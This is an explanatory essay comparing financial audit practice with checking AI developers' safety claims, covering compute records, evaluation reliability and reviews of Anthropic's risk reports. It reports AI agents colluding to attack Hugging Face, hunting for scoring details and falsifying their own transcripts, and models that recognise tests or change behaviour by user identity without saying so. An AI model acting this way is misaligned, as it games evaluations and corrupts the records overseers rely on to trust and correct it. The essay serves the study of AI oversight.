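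Wirecard reported holding large sums in trust accounts in Asia, where partner firms supposedly processed card payments for it. On June 18, the company told investors in *Date for publication of annual and consolidated financial statements 2019 delayed* (2020) that its auditor, EY, could not find sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion of this cash, about a quarter of the balance sheet. Someone appeared to have sent EY false bank confirmations. Four days later, management conceded in *Statement of the Management Board about the current situation of the Company* (2020) that the money probably did not exist.

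Prosecutors allege that Wirecard managers spent years booking revenue from invented business. Recording an invented sale takes only a debit to the trust account and an equal credit to revenue, so the accounts would have balanced every year. The former chief executive, Markus Braun, maintains that the business was real and that others diverted the profits without his knowledge. The presiding judge in Munich said in September 2026 that the court had found no sign that the business existed, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. The verdict is due on January 14, 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

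The banks could have settled the question much earlier. Wirecard had claimed that the money was at OCBC Bank in Singapore before it moved to the Philippines, but OCBC said neither Wirecard nor its trustee had ever held an escrow account there (Fortune, 2020). According to DW's *Wirecard's missing billions 'not' in the Philippines*, the Philippine central bank's governor said the documents were fake and both banks named in them had denied having Wirecard as a client.

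### Why auditors write to the bank

Auditors rely heavily on other people's records to check a company's accounts. The $2 million that the software company owes for servers also appears in the supplier's books, as money it expects to receive. The supplier wants that money, so it has no reason to help the company understate the debt. An auditor can also confirm the cash with the bank, confirm the contract with the customer and count the servers in the data centre.

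PCAOB (2023) traces the American rule that auditors write to a company's customers to a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, whose auditors had missed invented stock and customer debts. The accountants' institute responded in 1939 by requiring auditors to ask customers directly what they owed. The PCAOB didn't specifically require auditors to confirm cash until 2023, though many larger audit firms already had a policy of doing so. It cited press reports about Wirecard among its reasons. Under the new rule, the auditor must either get confirmation from whoever holds the money or look directly at that outsider's records. The rule applies to financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025.

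Under the new rule, auditors must choose what to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies themselves, so that the company can't interfere. PCAOB inspectors had found audits in which the company's own staff sent the requests or collected the answers. Auditors sometimes use "negative" requests, which ask the recipient to reply only if a figure is wrong. These are not enough by themselves under the rule, because someone who doesn't reply may have agreed with the figure or thrown the letter away.

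An AI disclosure can therefore be checked without a trial balance, but checking it requires other records of the same facts, preferably kept by someone with no reason to protect the developer.

### Reconciling a training run

Training compute is the best candidate. AI researchers estimate it with a simple formula:

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's prediction. It does about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these "active" parameters count.

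Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion, or 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The developer also reports using 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation, meaning that the chips did 40% of the work they theoretically could. Together they performed 8 × 10^18 useful operations a second, so the run should have taken 3 million seconds, or about 35 days.

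An auditor can compare this with several other records. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and rents for $2 an hour, the records should look roughly like this:

| Record | Who keeps it | What it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases or rentals | Chip supplier or cloud company | 20,000 chips |
| Scheduling logs, which list the jobs each chip ran | Developer or cloud company | About 16.7 million chip-hours |
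| Electricity bills | Power company | About 23 gigawatt-hours |
| Rental invoices | Cloud company | About $33 million |

This comes close to what a financial auditor does. The power company and the chip supplier keep their records because they want to be paid, and two competent auditors with access to those records would probably reach similar answers. Casper and colleagues make a related case for separate cost and compute thresholds, since each can guard against error or fraud in the other. A developer that buys services from another AI company may not know how much computing they took, but it has an invoice for them. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see, among other things, records of how a developer allocates its compute.

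The match is much looser than a trial balance, which must agree to the cent. At 30% utilisation the same run takes 46 days, and at 50% it takes 28, so a developer could hide a lot of extra training by misreporting utilisation. The formula also leaves out abandoned runs, computer-generated training data and much of the later training in which a model practises on problems.

A mismatch also doesn't prove that the developer lied. Suppose the electricity bills show that the 20,000 chips ran at full power for 150 days. At 40% utilisation, that comes to just over 10^26 operations, enough to cross the threshold in the state laws if it all went into one model. But the developer may have spent the other 115 days running experiments or serving customers. The auditor would need the scheduling logs to find out, and a developer that owns its data centres writes these logs itself. A cloud company's logs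 would be better evidence, although some cloud companies own stakes in the developers they serve.

A developer could copy WorldCom's method. Casper and colleagues propose an exemption for safety work, which would give a developer close to a legal threshold a reason to relabel ordinary training as safety work. The chips, power and total hours would still match. The developer would have to justify the exemption in its itemised report, but the auditor would still have to judge whether the label was right, as with WorldCom's line costs.

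Even a perfect reconciliation would verify only an input. The electricity bill would be the same whether the model refused 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, as the developer reported, or 60%.

### Checking tests and incidents

The records closest to a safety claim are the transcripts of the tests behind it. If a developer reports that its model completed 12 of 200 dangerous tasks, an auditor can read all 200 transcripts, regrade them and count the completed tasks. Like a trial balance, this shows whether the published figure follows from the underlying records. It would reveal a miscount or lenient grading, but not a badly chosen set of tasks.

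It also wouldn't reveal an unreported run. A developer could run the same evaluation five times, publish the lowest score and hand over genuine transcripts of that one run. An auditor might find the other four runs in the compute scheduling logs. A standard-setter could require developers to number every run of a safety evaluation before it starts and account for all the numbers afterwards, as a business does with the numbered cheques in its chequebook.

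A second evaluator who repeats the tests produces evidence that the developer didn't write. But the evaluator still depends on the developer for access to the model and needs a way to confirm that it is the version the public will use. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information, and that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings.

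A bank confirms a balance by looking up a debt it owes, while a second evaluator makes another estimate of something neither party can look up. If both evaluators use the same flawed test, they will probably get the same wrong answer.

Incident reports offer a more promising comparison. An auditor could take the developer's internal list of incidents, pick out those that meet the legal definition and check that each one reached the regulator. This would expose a company that hid incidents it knew about. Some incidents also leave records outside the company. If an AI agent deletes a customer's database, the customer will have its own logs and a strong reason to complain.

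But the developer may never notice the most worrying incidents, and someone who used a model to plan an attack won't report it. An empty incident log is therefore a bit like an unanswered negative confirmation request. Either could mean that nothing went wrong, or that nobody who knew of a problem had a reason to report it.

### Could better logs supply an equation?

None of these comparisons works like the accounting equation, because a safety claim doesn't have to equal anything else. When the software company buys servers on credit, its bookkeeper has to record both the servers and an equal debt, and the books won't balance if either is missing. A developer that weakens a safeguard doesn't have to change any other figure in its records by a matching amount. The developer can report that a model is safe, and later that the next one is safer, without contradicting anything in its books.

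Developers could build some equations out of their logs. For instance, every request to a model must end in some outcome, so:

**requests received = requests answered + requests refused by the model + requests blocked by filters + requests that failed**

Suppose a developer received 10 million requests in a day, and its logs show 9.6 million answered, 200,000 refused, 100,000 blocked and 50,000 failed. These add up to 9.95 million, so the logs are missing 50,000 requests, and an auditor can ask where they went. Customers could provide an outside check on the total, because many of them pay by usage and have reason to dispute an inflated bill. A checked total would also help supply the denominator missing from incident rates.

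Suppose that 500 of the answers helped someone write malware, but the developer's software classified them as ordinary programming help. The outcome counts would still add up. As at WorldCom, the mistake is in the classification, and somebody has to read the conversations to find it. An auditor can count a model's answers from the logs, but to decide whether an answer was dangerous, someone has to judge its content and what the user could do with it.

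This limits what auditors can learn from telemetry, the data that running software automatically records about its own operation. Telemetry could still provide an audit trail, because the logs that Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss's AI Disclosures Project wants auditors to build on include traces, which follow a request through each part of a system. The project's other proposal is to build disclosure into protocols, the shared rules that separate pieces of software use to communicate.

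Protocols may be the more useful half of that idea for verification. Suppose one company's AI agent books a flight through an airline's system. If the protocol requires both companies to record the request in the same format, an auditor can compare the two records. If the agent's developer deletes the booking from its own log, the airline will still have a copy. This is the closest thing in AI to a supplier's books, but it works only for actions that involve an outsider. It wouldn't cover an agent that tampers with its developer's own computers, or a model that gives a user dangerous advice in conversation.

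To check disclosures against a developer's logs, auditors need some assurance that the developer hasn't edited them. The developer could send an outsider a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later changed them. This would let auditors detect changes made after an accident, but not events the developer never logged.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits and regard level 1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and judge levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Auditors rely more heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out serious deception only at level 4. Financial audits don't rule out deception either, as the Wirecard fraud showed, but an auditor who doubts a company's cash balance can ask the bank to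 confirm it.

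## How reliable are AI evaluations next to accounting estimates?

An auditor can confirm a company's cash balance with its bank, but accountants have to estimate many other figures, such as how much a lender will lose to defaults or what a business that isn't for sale is worth. The PCAOB's *AS 2501*, the American rule for auditing these estimates, says that they generally involve "subjective assumptions and measurement uncertainty". They are a fairer comparison for AI evaluations than a cash balance is.

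### How accountants grade their own guesses

Fair value is the price a company would get for an asset if it sold it in an orderly way on the date of the accounts. The IFRS Foundation's international rule and its American counterpart both sort the inputs to this estimate into three levels. Suppose the software company holds three investments:

| Level | What the estimate rests on | Investment | Fair value |
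|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A quoted price for the identical asset in an active market | 100,000 listed shares at $50 | $5 million |
| 2 | Other facts that outsiders can observe, such as interest rates or the prices of similar assets | A rarely traded bond, priced from the yields on similar bonds | $3 million |
| 3 | The company's own assumptions | A 10% stake in a private business | $16 million to $25 million |

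If a Level 1 price exists, the company has to use it, normally without adjustment. It multiplies the price by the number of shares it holds, even if selling them all at once would push the price down.

The Level 3 figure comes from a model. Suppose the company expects the stake to bring in $2 million a year indefinitely. It divides that income by a discount rate, the yearly return a buyer would demand. The stake is worth $20 million at 10%, $25 million at 8% and $16 million at 12.5%. A manager who wanted to report better results could argue for 8%.

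The rule limits this freedom. The company must use the assumptions that buyers would make, and adjust its own data if there are signs that buyers would use different data. If it paid a fair price of $20 million for the stake, it must calibrate its model to give $20 million on the day of the purchase. An estimate with inputs from several levels is assigned the lowest level of any input that matters. On that basis, nearly every assessment of catastrophic AI risk would be at Level 3, because even a carefully measured test score has to be combined with a guess about who might attempt an attack.

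Banks make a similar estimate when they set aside money for loans that borrowers won't repay. If a bank lends $1 billion, expects 2% of it to default and expects to lose 40% of whatever defaults, its allowance is $8 million. If it expects 5% to default, the allowance is $20 million, and the extra $12 million comes out of its profit.

According to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet*, accounting estimates are becoming more common and more significant, and its inspectors keep finding deficiencies in how auditors check them. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* lists allowances for credit losses among the estimates open to management bias, and warns that auditors may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that supports it.

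A bank that estimates its loan losses eventually finds out how many borrowers defaulted, and can use that to correct its next estimate. An AI developer could do the same for common failures, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. For example, it could predict before release how often a model will give wrong medical advice, then check the prediction against a sample of real conversations.

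### Does the test measure the danger?

The most basic question about a test is how well it measures what it is said to measure, which is called its construct validity. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, recall the headlines when OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the bar exam, although passing the exam differs from practising law. Safety tests have the same problem. A model may answer every question about a virus correctly and still give little help to someone trying to grow it in a laboratory.

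Even a simple behaviour can be hard to measure reliably. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, built the RealityTest benchmark to find out whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user wants to know. It put human-written questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models. When asked directly, the text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. But the wording of the question explained more of the variation in the answers (26–37%) than the choice of model did (10–18%).

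A developer that writes its own test questions, or has a machine write them, could honestly report a high score from a narrow set of questions while most of its users saw different behaviour. AISI found that in ambiguous situations only 31% of people asked about identity directly, and that their questions were far more varied than machine-written ones. Even the best model disclosed that it was an AI less than 30% of the time when given a single instruction to hide it. RealityTest covers only this one behaviour, which graders can recognise fairly easily. Deception or readiness to help an attacker would probably be harder to test.

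Two accountants may use discount rates of 8% and 12.5% for the same Level 3 estimate, but both are estimating what a buyer would pay. Two teams that each test a model for "honesty", however, may be measuring different properties.

### Effort, leaked questions and luck

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, gives figures for several other sources of error. It consists of tasks that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers chose questions that at least one recent model had got wrong, wrote several variants of each, and dropped a question if fewer than three out of four people could solve the original. That left 251 families of related questions.

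The team then audited the families of questions and discarded 115 of them, nearly half, for faults such as ambiguous wording or a wrong reference answer. The share may be lower in other benchmarks, because choosing questions that models fail also tends to select faulty ones. But a benchmark whose makers skip this audit could score models against many wrong answers. The final exam has 136 families of four questions, and the team put each question to 18 models six times.

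Scores depended heavily on elicitation, which is what testers do to bring out a model's full ability. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before they answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reliably solved 35.3% of the families at low effort and 67.6% at its highest setting.

No standard correction exists for the effort setting, because models differ in how much they gain from higher effort. At full effort, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat the older GPT-6 Astra by 9 points, 92.4% to 83.4%. At low effort, the older model's score fell by only 2.5 points and the newer model's by at least 18. The older model therefore led by more than 6 points, and someone who saw only the low-effort scores would wrongly conclude that it was more capable. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer that tests at low effort will get a reassuring score, even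 though an attacker can choose the higher setting.

Test questions can also leak into training. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include published tests and their answers. Suppose a model could answer half the questions on a 200-question test without having seen them, but it has memorized the answers to 40 of the 200 from its training data. It will get those 40 right plus half of the other 160, for a score of 60% instead of 50%. The leak makes a model look more dangerous than it is if the test measures dangerous knowledge, and safer than it is if the test checks whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

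Kelly and colleagues tried to prevent models from answering from memory by writing new questions and keeping 432 of the 544 private. In 8% of wrong answers, the model still solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the question had changed, which suggests it was relying on memory. These mistakes were visible because the questions had been altered. A model that has memorized the answer to an unaltered question gets it right, so there is no mistake to reveal the memorization.

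FASB wants financial information to be verifiable, but outsiders can't inspect the exam's private questions. They have to trust Google, which sells some of the models it is testing. Google published 112 of the questions as a sample, and the exam doesn't seem to have favored its models, since OpenAI's took the top two places. But a standard-setter would probably want an independent body to hold the private questions.

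An evaluation score also depends on luck in which tasks are chosen. If a developer's model completes 12 of 200 dangerous tasks, or 6%, and those tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3.5% to 10%. If the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards at 8%, the result doesn't settle whether the model needs them, but a system card that reports only the 6% makes the question look settled.

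Kelly and colleagues publish these ranges. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 79.1%, each plus or minus 6.4 points, so either could be the more reliable model. The ranges are wider for parts of the exam. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 88.9% on the 18 families that test reasoning and language, with a range of 72% to 100%. The team calculated the ranges by resampling whole families of questions, because a model that fails one question is slightly more likely to fail others in the same family. Treating all 544 questions as independent would have made the results look more precise than they were.

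Readers of a system card often can't work out such a range themselves. Brundage and colleagues found that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether its conclusions apply more widely.

### Right once, or right every time

Humanity's First Exam is meant mainly to measure consistency. Most benchmarks report how often a model gets a question right on a single try, or whether it succeeds at least once in several tries. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

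| Model | At least 1 right in 16 | Right on a single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.5% | 74.8% | 25.6% |

One mistake can make these scores differ widely. Suppose a model answers a question correctly five times out of six. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers, and all of them include at least one correct answer, so the model scores 100% on "at least one right in four". But only 5 of the 15 leave out the wrong answer, so it scores 33% on "all four right". This is why Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every answer has to be right.

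The exam probably exaggerates how unreliable models are in everyday use, because its authors looked for questions that models get wrong. The scores also depend on choices that resemble accounting policies. The exam counts a refusal as a failure, for example, on the grounds that a model shouldn't refuse harmless questions. If refusals had counted as correct, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

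Which score matters depends on the danger. A hospital that relies on a model for routine work needs consistency, but someone seeking help with an attack can keep asking and may need only one success. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer could still truthfully report that the model refuses 99% of the time. A safety standard would need to specify how many attempts a test allows and which score the developer must publish.

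### When the model recognises the test

Accounting estimates suffer from versions of all these errors. Managers choose convenient assumptions, samples of loans turn out to be unrepresentative, and valuation models omit relevant factors. But an office block doesn't change because a valuer is visiting. When WorldCom's managers disguised its costs, its telephone network worked as before. Loans don't react to being written down either, although people may, as when lenders abandon the bank that holds them.

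Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it may lead the model to behave better than usual or hide an ability. Researchers from Apollo Research and the MATS training programme gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes the leading models of the time as surprisingly good at telling the two apart. In October, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests, according to its own system card. In one case the evaluators conceded that their test for political flattery had been "somewhat clumsy".

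Testers can make their tests more realistic, but models may still detect them from other clues. In some tests, testers write an answer and show it to the model as if the model had given it earlier. AISI found that when the planted answer went against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences and testers asked about it, the model recognised it as planted in 9–35% of cases, with no false positives. Models also often returned to their usual position without mentioning that anything was wrong.

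Models may also respond to who is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this with Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, which published the results as *User awareness in frontier models* in August 2026. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can show the model the user's email address. They made up accounts for 280 identities, 70 each of well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. For each identity, they asked Claude to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer and respond to a borderline request.

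The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problem. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. The invented colleagues had a weaker effect in the same direction, so an employer's name alone seems to make some difference.

Individual users could matter much more. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own predictions fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with other users on 24 models from six families, and 22 of the models were less confident when she was the user. They picked her because her effect was one of the largest, so the comparison shows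 that the pattern is widespread but doesn't show its usual size.

A shift of 1.4 points wouldn't change the verdict of most safety tests. More worryingly, the effect is getting harder to detect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can read it for signs that the model has recognised them. In these tests, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning records, and GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, did so in 64%. The newest GPT and Claude models do so in less than 3%, but their behaviour still shifts. Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception to this trend, at 63%.

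In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that "We don't really know how to solve it as a field". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think they are looking. Steinhardt was unconvinced, because samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Sampling would work well for habits such as flattery, which turn up every day, but it would reveal little about how a model would respond to a request for help with a biological weapon if hardly anyone has made such a request.

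METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much more extreme reaction to a test. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. About 700 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be looking for information about how the test was scored, more than for the answers. The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified passages.

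This was one incident, involving models under unusual pressure, and METR's investigators could reconstruct much of what had happened. But an auditor who regrades a test from its transcripts assumes the transcripts accurately record what the model did, and they may not if the model can alter them. An auditor checking inventory doesn't have this problem, because warehouse stock can't edit the inventory list. Auditors of AI tests need records that neither the model nor the developer can change.

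### Tests in place of standards

Abdu and Jacobs see the unreliability of the tests as only part of the problem. They argue that AI companies and governments also treat evaluations as if they were standards. They define a standard as a technical procedure that experts agree on by consensus, usually through a recognised body. In other industries, engineers use evaluations to check whether a product meets an existing standard. In AI, the evaluations came first, and people now talk about them as though experts had already agreed on standards.

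Abdu and Jacobs think this has two harmful effects. A company can choose the tests that suit it, because there is little consensus on which test to use for which purpose. And because writing a test looks like a technical job, engineers end up making political decisions, such as whose safety counts and which harms matter. They make these decisions in fields like child protection and elections, where other people have the expertise. Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to make sure that standards come before evaluations, and that specialists in each harm and representatives of the public are involved in both.

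The comparison with accounting holds for the choice of tests. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests and publishes the 5 with the best results. Each published figure could be accurate, but the overall picture would still be false. FASB requires companies to report revenue whether it is good or bad. An AI standard-setter could similarly name the required tests before anyone knows the results.

It seems less important that AI evaluations came before standards for them. Practice came first in accounting too, and nobody could have written a sensible rule about wording before AISI measured how much wording matters. Abdu and Jacobs are also too quick to treat companies' safety claims as marketing. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model often recognised its tests, which gave readers a reason to trust the other results less.

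### Publishing the doubt along with the number

A defender of safety standards could reply that accounting doesn't ban unreliable numbers. It requires companies to show how unreliable they are. Deloitte's *11.2 Fair Value Disclosures Requirements* sets out the American rules for Level 3 estimates, and a safety standard could copy most of them:

| What a public company discloses about a Level 3 estimate | What a developer could disclose about an evaluation |
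|---|---|
| The valuation technique, and the reason for any change | The test, the grading method, and the reason for any change since the last model |
| The range and average of its main assumptions | The reasoning effort, tools and number of attempts, with the range of scores |
| How different assumptions could change the value | How much the score rose with more effort, and whether it was still rising |
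| What moved the value during the year, such as gains, purchases and sales | How much of the change in score came from the model and how much from the test |

The software company would have to disclose that it used a discount rate of 10% for its private stake, and explain how a different rate could change the value. An investor who thinks 10% is too low can then adjust the value. The IFRS Foundation's version requires more for financial assets such as this one. If another reasonable assumption would change the value significantly, the company has to disclose by how much.

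The last row of the table may be the most useful for AI. Suppose one model completes 20% of the tasks in a danger test, and its successor completes 12% in a revised test. If the developer also ran the old test on the new model and got 18%, the new model would account for only 2 points of the 8-point drop, and the new test for the other 6. Without that extra run, readers might think the developer had made its model much safer when it had mostly made the test harder.

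None of this needs new science. Kelly and colleagues published their settings, ranges and grading rules, along with the effect of counting refusals differently. Brundage and colleagues would also have an audit finding lapse when its main assumptions no longer hold. They want auditors to be able to set their own measures, since a range chosen by the developer can be too narrow. Accounting has required disclosures like these for years, but the PCAOB still counts estimates among the riskiest parts of an audit.

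Disclosure works best for errors that testers can explore by changing a setting. They can raise the effort, repeat the question or use a fresh set of questions, and publish the results. Disclosure works less well for construct validity. A developer can describe its virology test in full, but readers still won't know how much a model that scores 60% helps someone make a weapon. Researchers would need different evidence for that, such as an experiment that compares novices who have the model with novices who don't. Full descriptions also make the questions more likely to end up in the next model's training data.

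Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, is an even harder problem. A company that changes the discount rate in its model doesn't change the private business it is valuing, so the range of $16 million to $25 million shows how much the estimate depends on that rate. If an AI model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, a developer could repeat the test a thousand times and publish a very narrow range around the wrong figure. The developer could also report how often the model mentioned being tested, but a low rate is less reassuring now that the newest models can change their behaviour without saying why.

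## How would anyone find out that a disclosure was wrong?

Accountants publish wrong figures too, but errors in profit tend to become apparent over time because a company's total profit over its whole life must equal the cash that came in minus the cash that went out, excluding money that the owners put in or took out. Accounting rules determine only how much of that total belongs to each year.

### How an early sale comes back

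Suppose a training firm stays in business for three years. Each year its customers pay $10 million and it spends $8 million, so it earns $2 million a year and $6 million in total. To make the first year look better, the managers count $3 million of the second year's revenue in the first.

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash received minus cash paid | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
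| Profit, reported honestly | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Profit, with $3 million booked early | 5 | −1 | 2 | 6 |
| Profit, if the managers then hide the shortfall | 5 | 5 | −4 | 6 |

The overstatement causes a loss in year 2, when the firm teaches courses whose revenue it has already counted. To report $5 million again, the managers have to take $6 million from year 3: $3 million to replace the revenue they counted early and $3 million to overstate year 2 by the same amount. In the last year, there is no later revenue to take.

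The error carries over into the next year, because each year's accounts start from the previous year's closing balances. At the end of year 1, the firm's books show $3 million that customers supposedly owe. If the customers pay, the money settles that debt and can't count as revenue again. If they don't, an auditor will ask why the debt is still unpaid.

Wrong accounts can go undetected for a long time. A growing company can cover each year's shortfall with the next year's larger sales, and Wirecard's missing cash had reached €1.9 billion before its auditor refused to sign off on the accounts. Correcting the accounts doesn't repay investors who bought shares in the meantime.

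A company that finds a material error in its published accounts must restate them by publishing corrected figures. An American public company must also announce within four business days that investors should no longer rely on the old figures. Since late 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover any bonuses that executives received because of the errors, even if the executives were not at fault.

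The number of restatements depends partly on how hard people look for errors. American companies announce several hundred in a typical recent year, but the total rose above a thousand in 2021. This was mainly because SEC staff had warned that many blank-cheque companies, which raise money to buy a private business, were accounting wrongly for their warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price).

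Standard-setters learn from these failures. After Enron kept debts off its balance sheet by placing them in partnerships, FASB tightened the rule on when a company must include such partnerships in its accounts. After the 2008 crisis, it stopped letting banks wait to report a loan loss until the loss was probable. Defaults and frauds happen every year, so standard-setters regularly get new evidence of which rules need fixing.

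### What a clean record can hide

A wrong claim about catastrophic AI risk may never be discovered in this way. Suppose a developer estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year, but the true figure is 1 in 20. There is still about a 60% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, and the estimate will appear correct throughout.

A developer's next system card also describes a new model and doesn't carry forward the last card's figures the way accounts carry forward a closing balance. If the old card was too optimistic, no figure in the new one has to make up the difference. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model and the software around it. By the time contrary evidence turns up, the claim may concern a product that nobody uses any more.

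People may instead learn of the error from the harm itself. A company can correct a revenue figure, and a court can order it to compensate investors, but neither remedy would do much after a pandemic.

Testing before release can't fill this gap either. If a model fails a fraction *p* of the time, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence. This rate is very close to 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

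| Tests passed, with no failures | Failure rate still possible | Failures at that rate in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. 1,000 clean tests may be plenty for a failure that annoys someone, but even the 300 million tests in the last row might not be enough for one that could kill thousands of people.

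These figures are also optimistic because they assume the tests are independent. Suppose the 1,000 tests are 50 requests, each reworded 20 times, and the model responds the same way to every version of a request. The developer then has only 50 independent tests, and the failure rate could be as high as about 6%, or 6 million failures in 100 million uses.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 real requests is of a kind the testers never thought of, and the model fails all of them. The model would then fail 100,000 times in 100 million uses, yet the developer could run a billion tests of the familiar kinds without seeing one of these failures. Attackers search for such gaps. Evaluation awareness creates another, because a model that can detect a test may behave differently during it than in real use.

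### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

With no catastrophes to count, a developer has to support its safety claims with indirect evidence. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly that they are bad at scheming without leaving signs in their written reasoning or their actions. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably stop most forms of it before they led to a catastrophe. The company rated the overall risk as low.

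Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the evidence against such capabilities comes from evaluations, and that a model with them might recognise an evaluation and hide what it can do.

In October, three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. They relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). A financial auditor, by contrast, would read the contracts and write to the bank. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

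Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on its safeguards and alignment training. Reassurance based on limited capability weakens with each more capable model.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A reader learns little from the word "low" if Anthropic might have written it even if the risk were moderate. METR's own judgement of what the models can do is better evidence than the rating.

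After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even the public description shows some of the difficulty. According to Mowshowitz, AI monitors read a large share of what Anthropic's models do inside the company, an AI filter then removes false alarms, and staff read about 50 transcripts a week. The filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's trials it also removed most of the real problems.

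An outside reviewer can still catch mistakes. When METR (2026) examined the February edition's section on automated research, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A financial auditor could catch the same kind of error. The more serious problem was that the survey was too small, and its answer options too coarse, to provide much evidence about the risk.

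METR agreed with the February rating of "very low" anyway, because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Some claims about AI can therefore be tested over time, because a great many people use a released model and somebody would probably notice if it could replace a research department. Outsiders can't provide that check on a model that stays inside the company, such as the one Anthropic calls Model 2.

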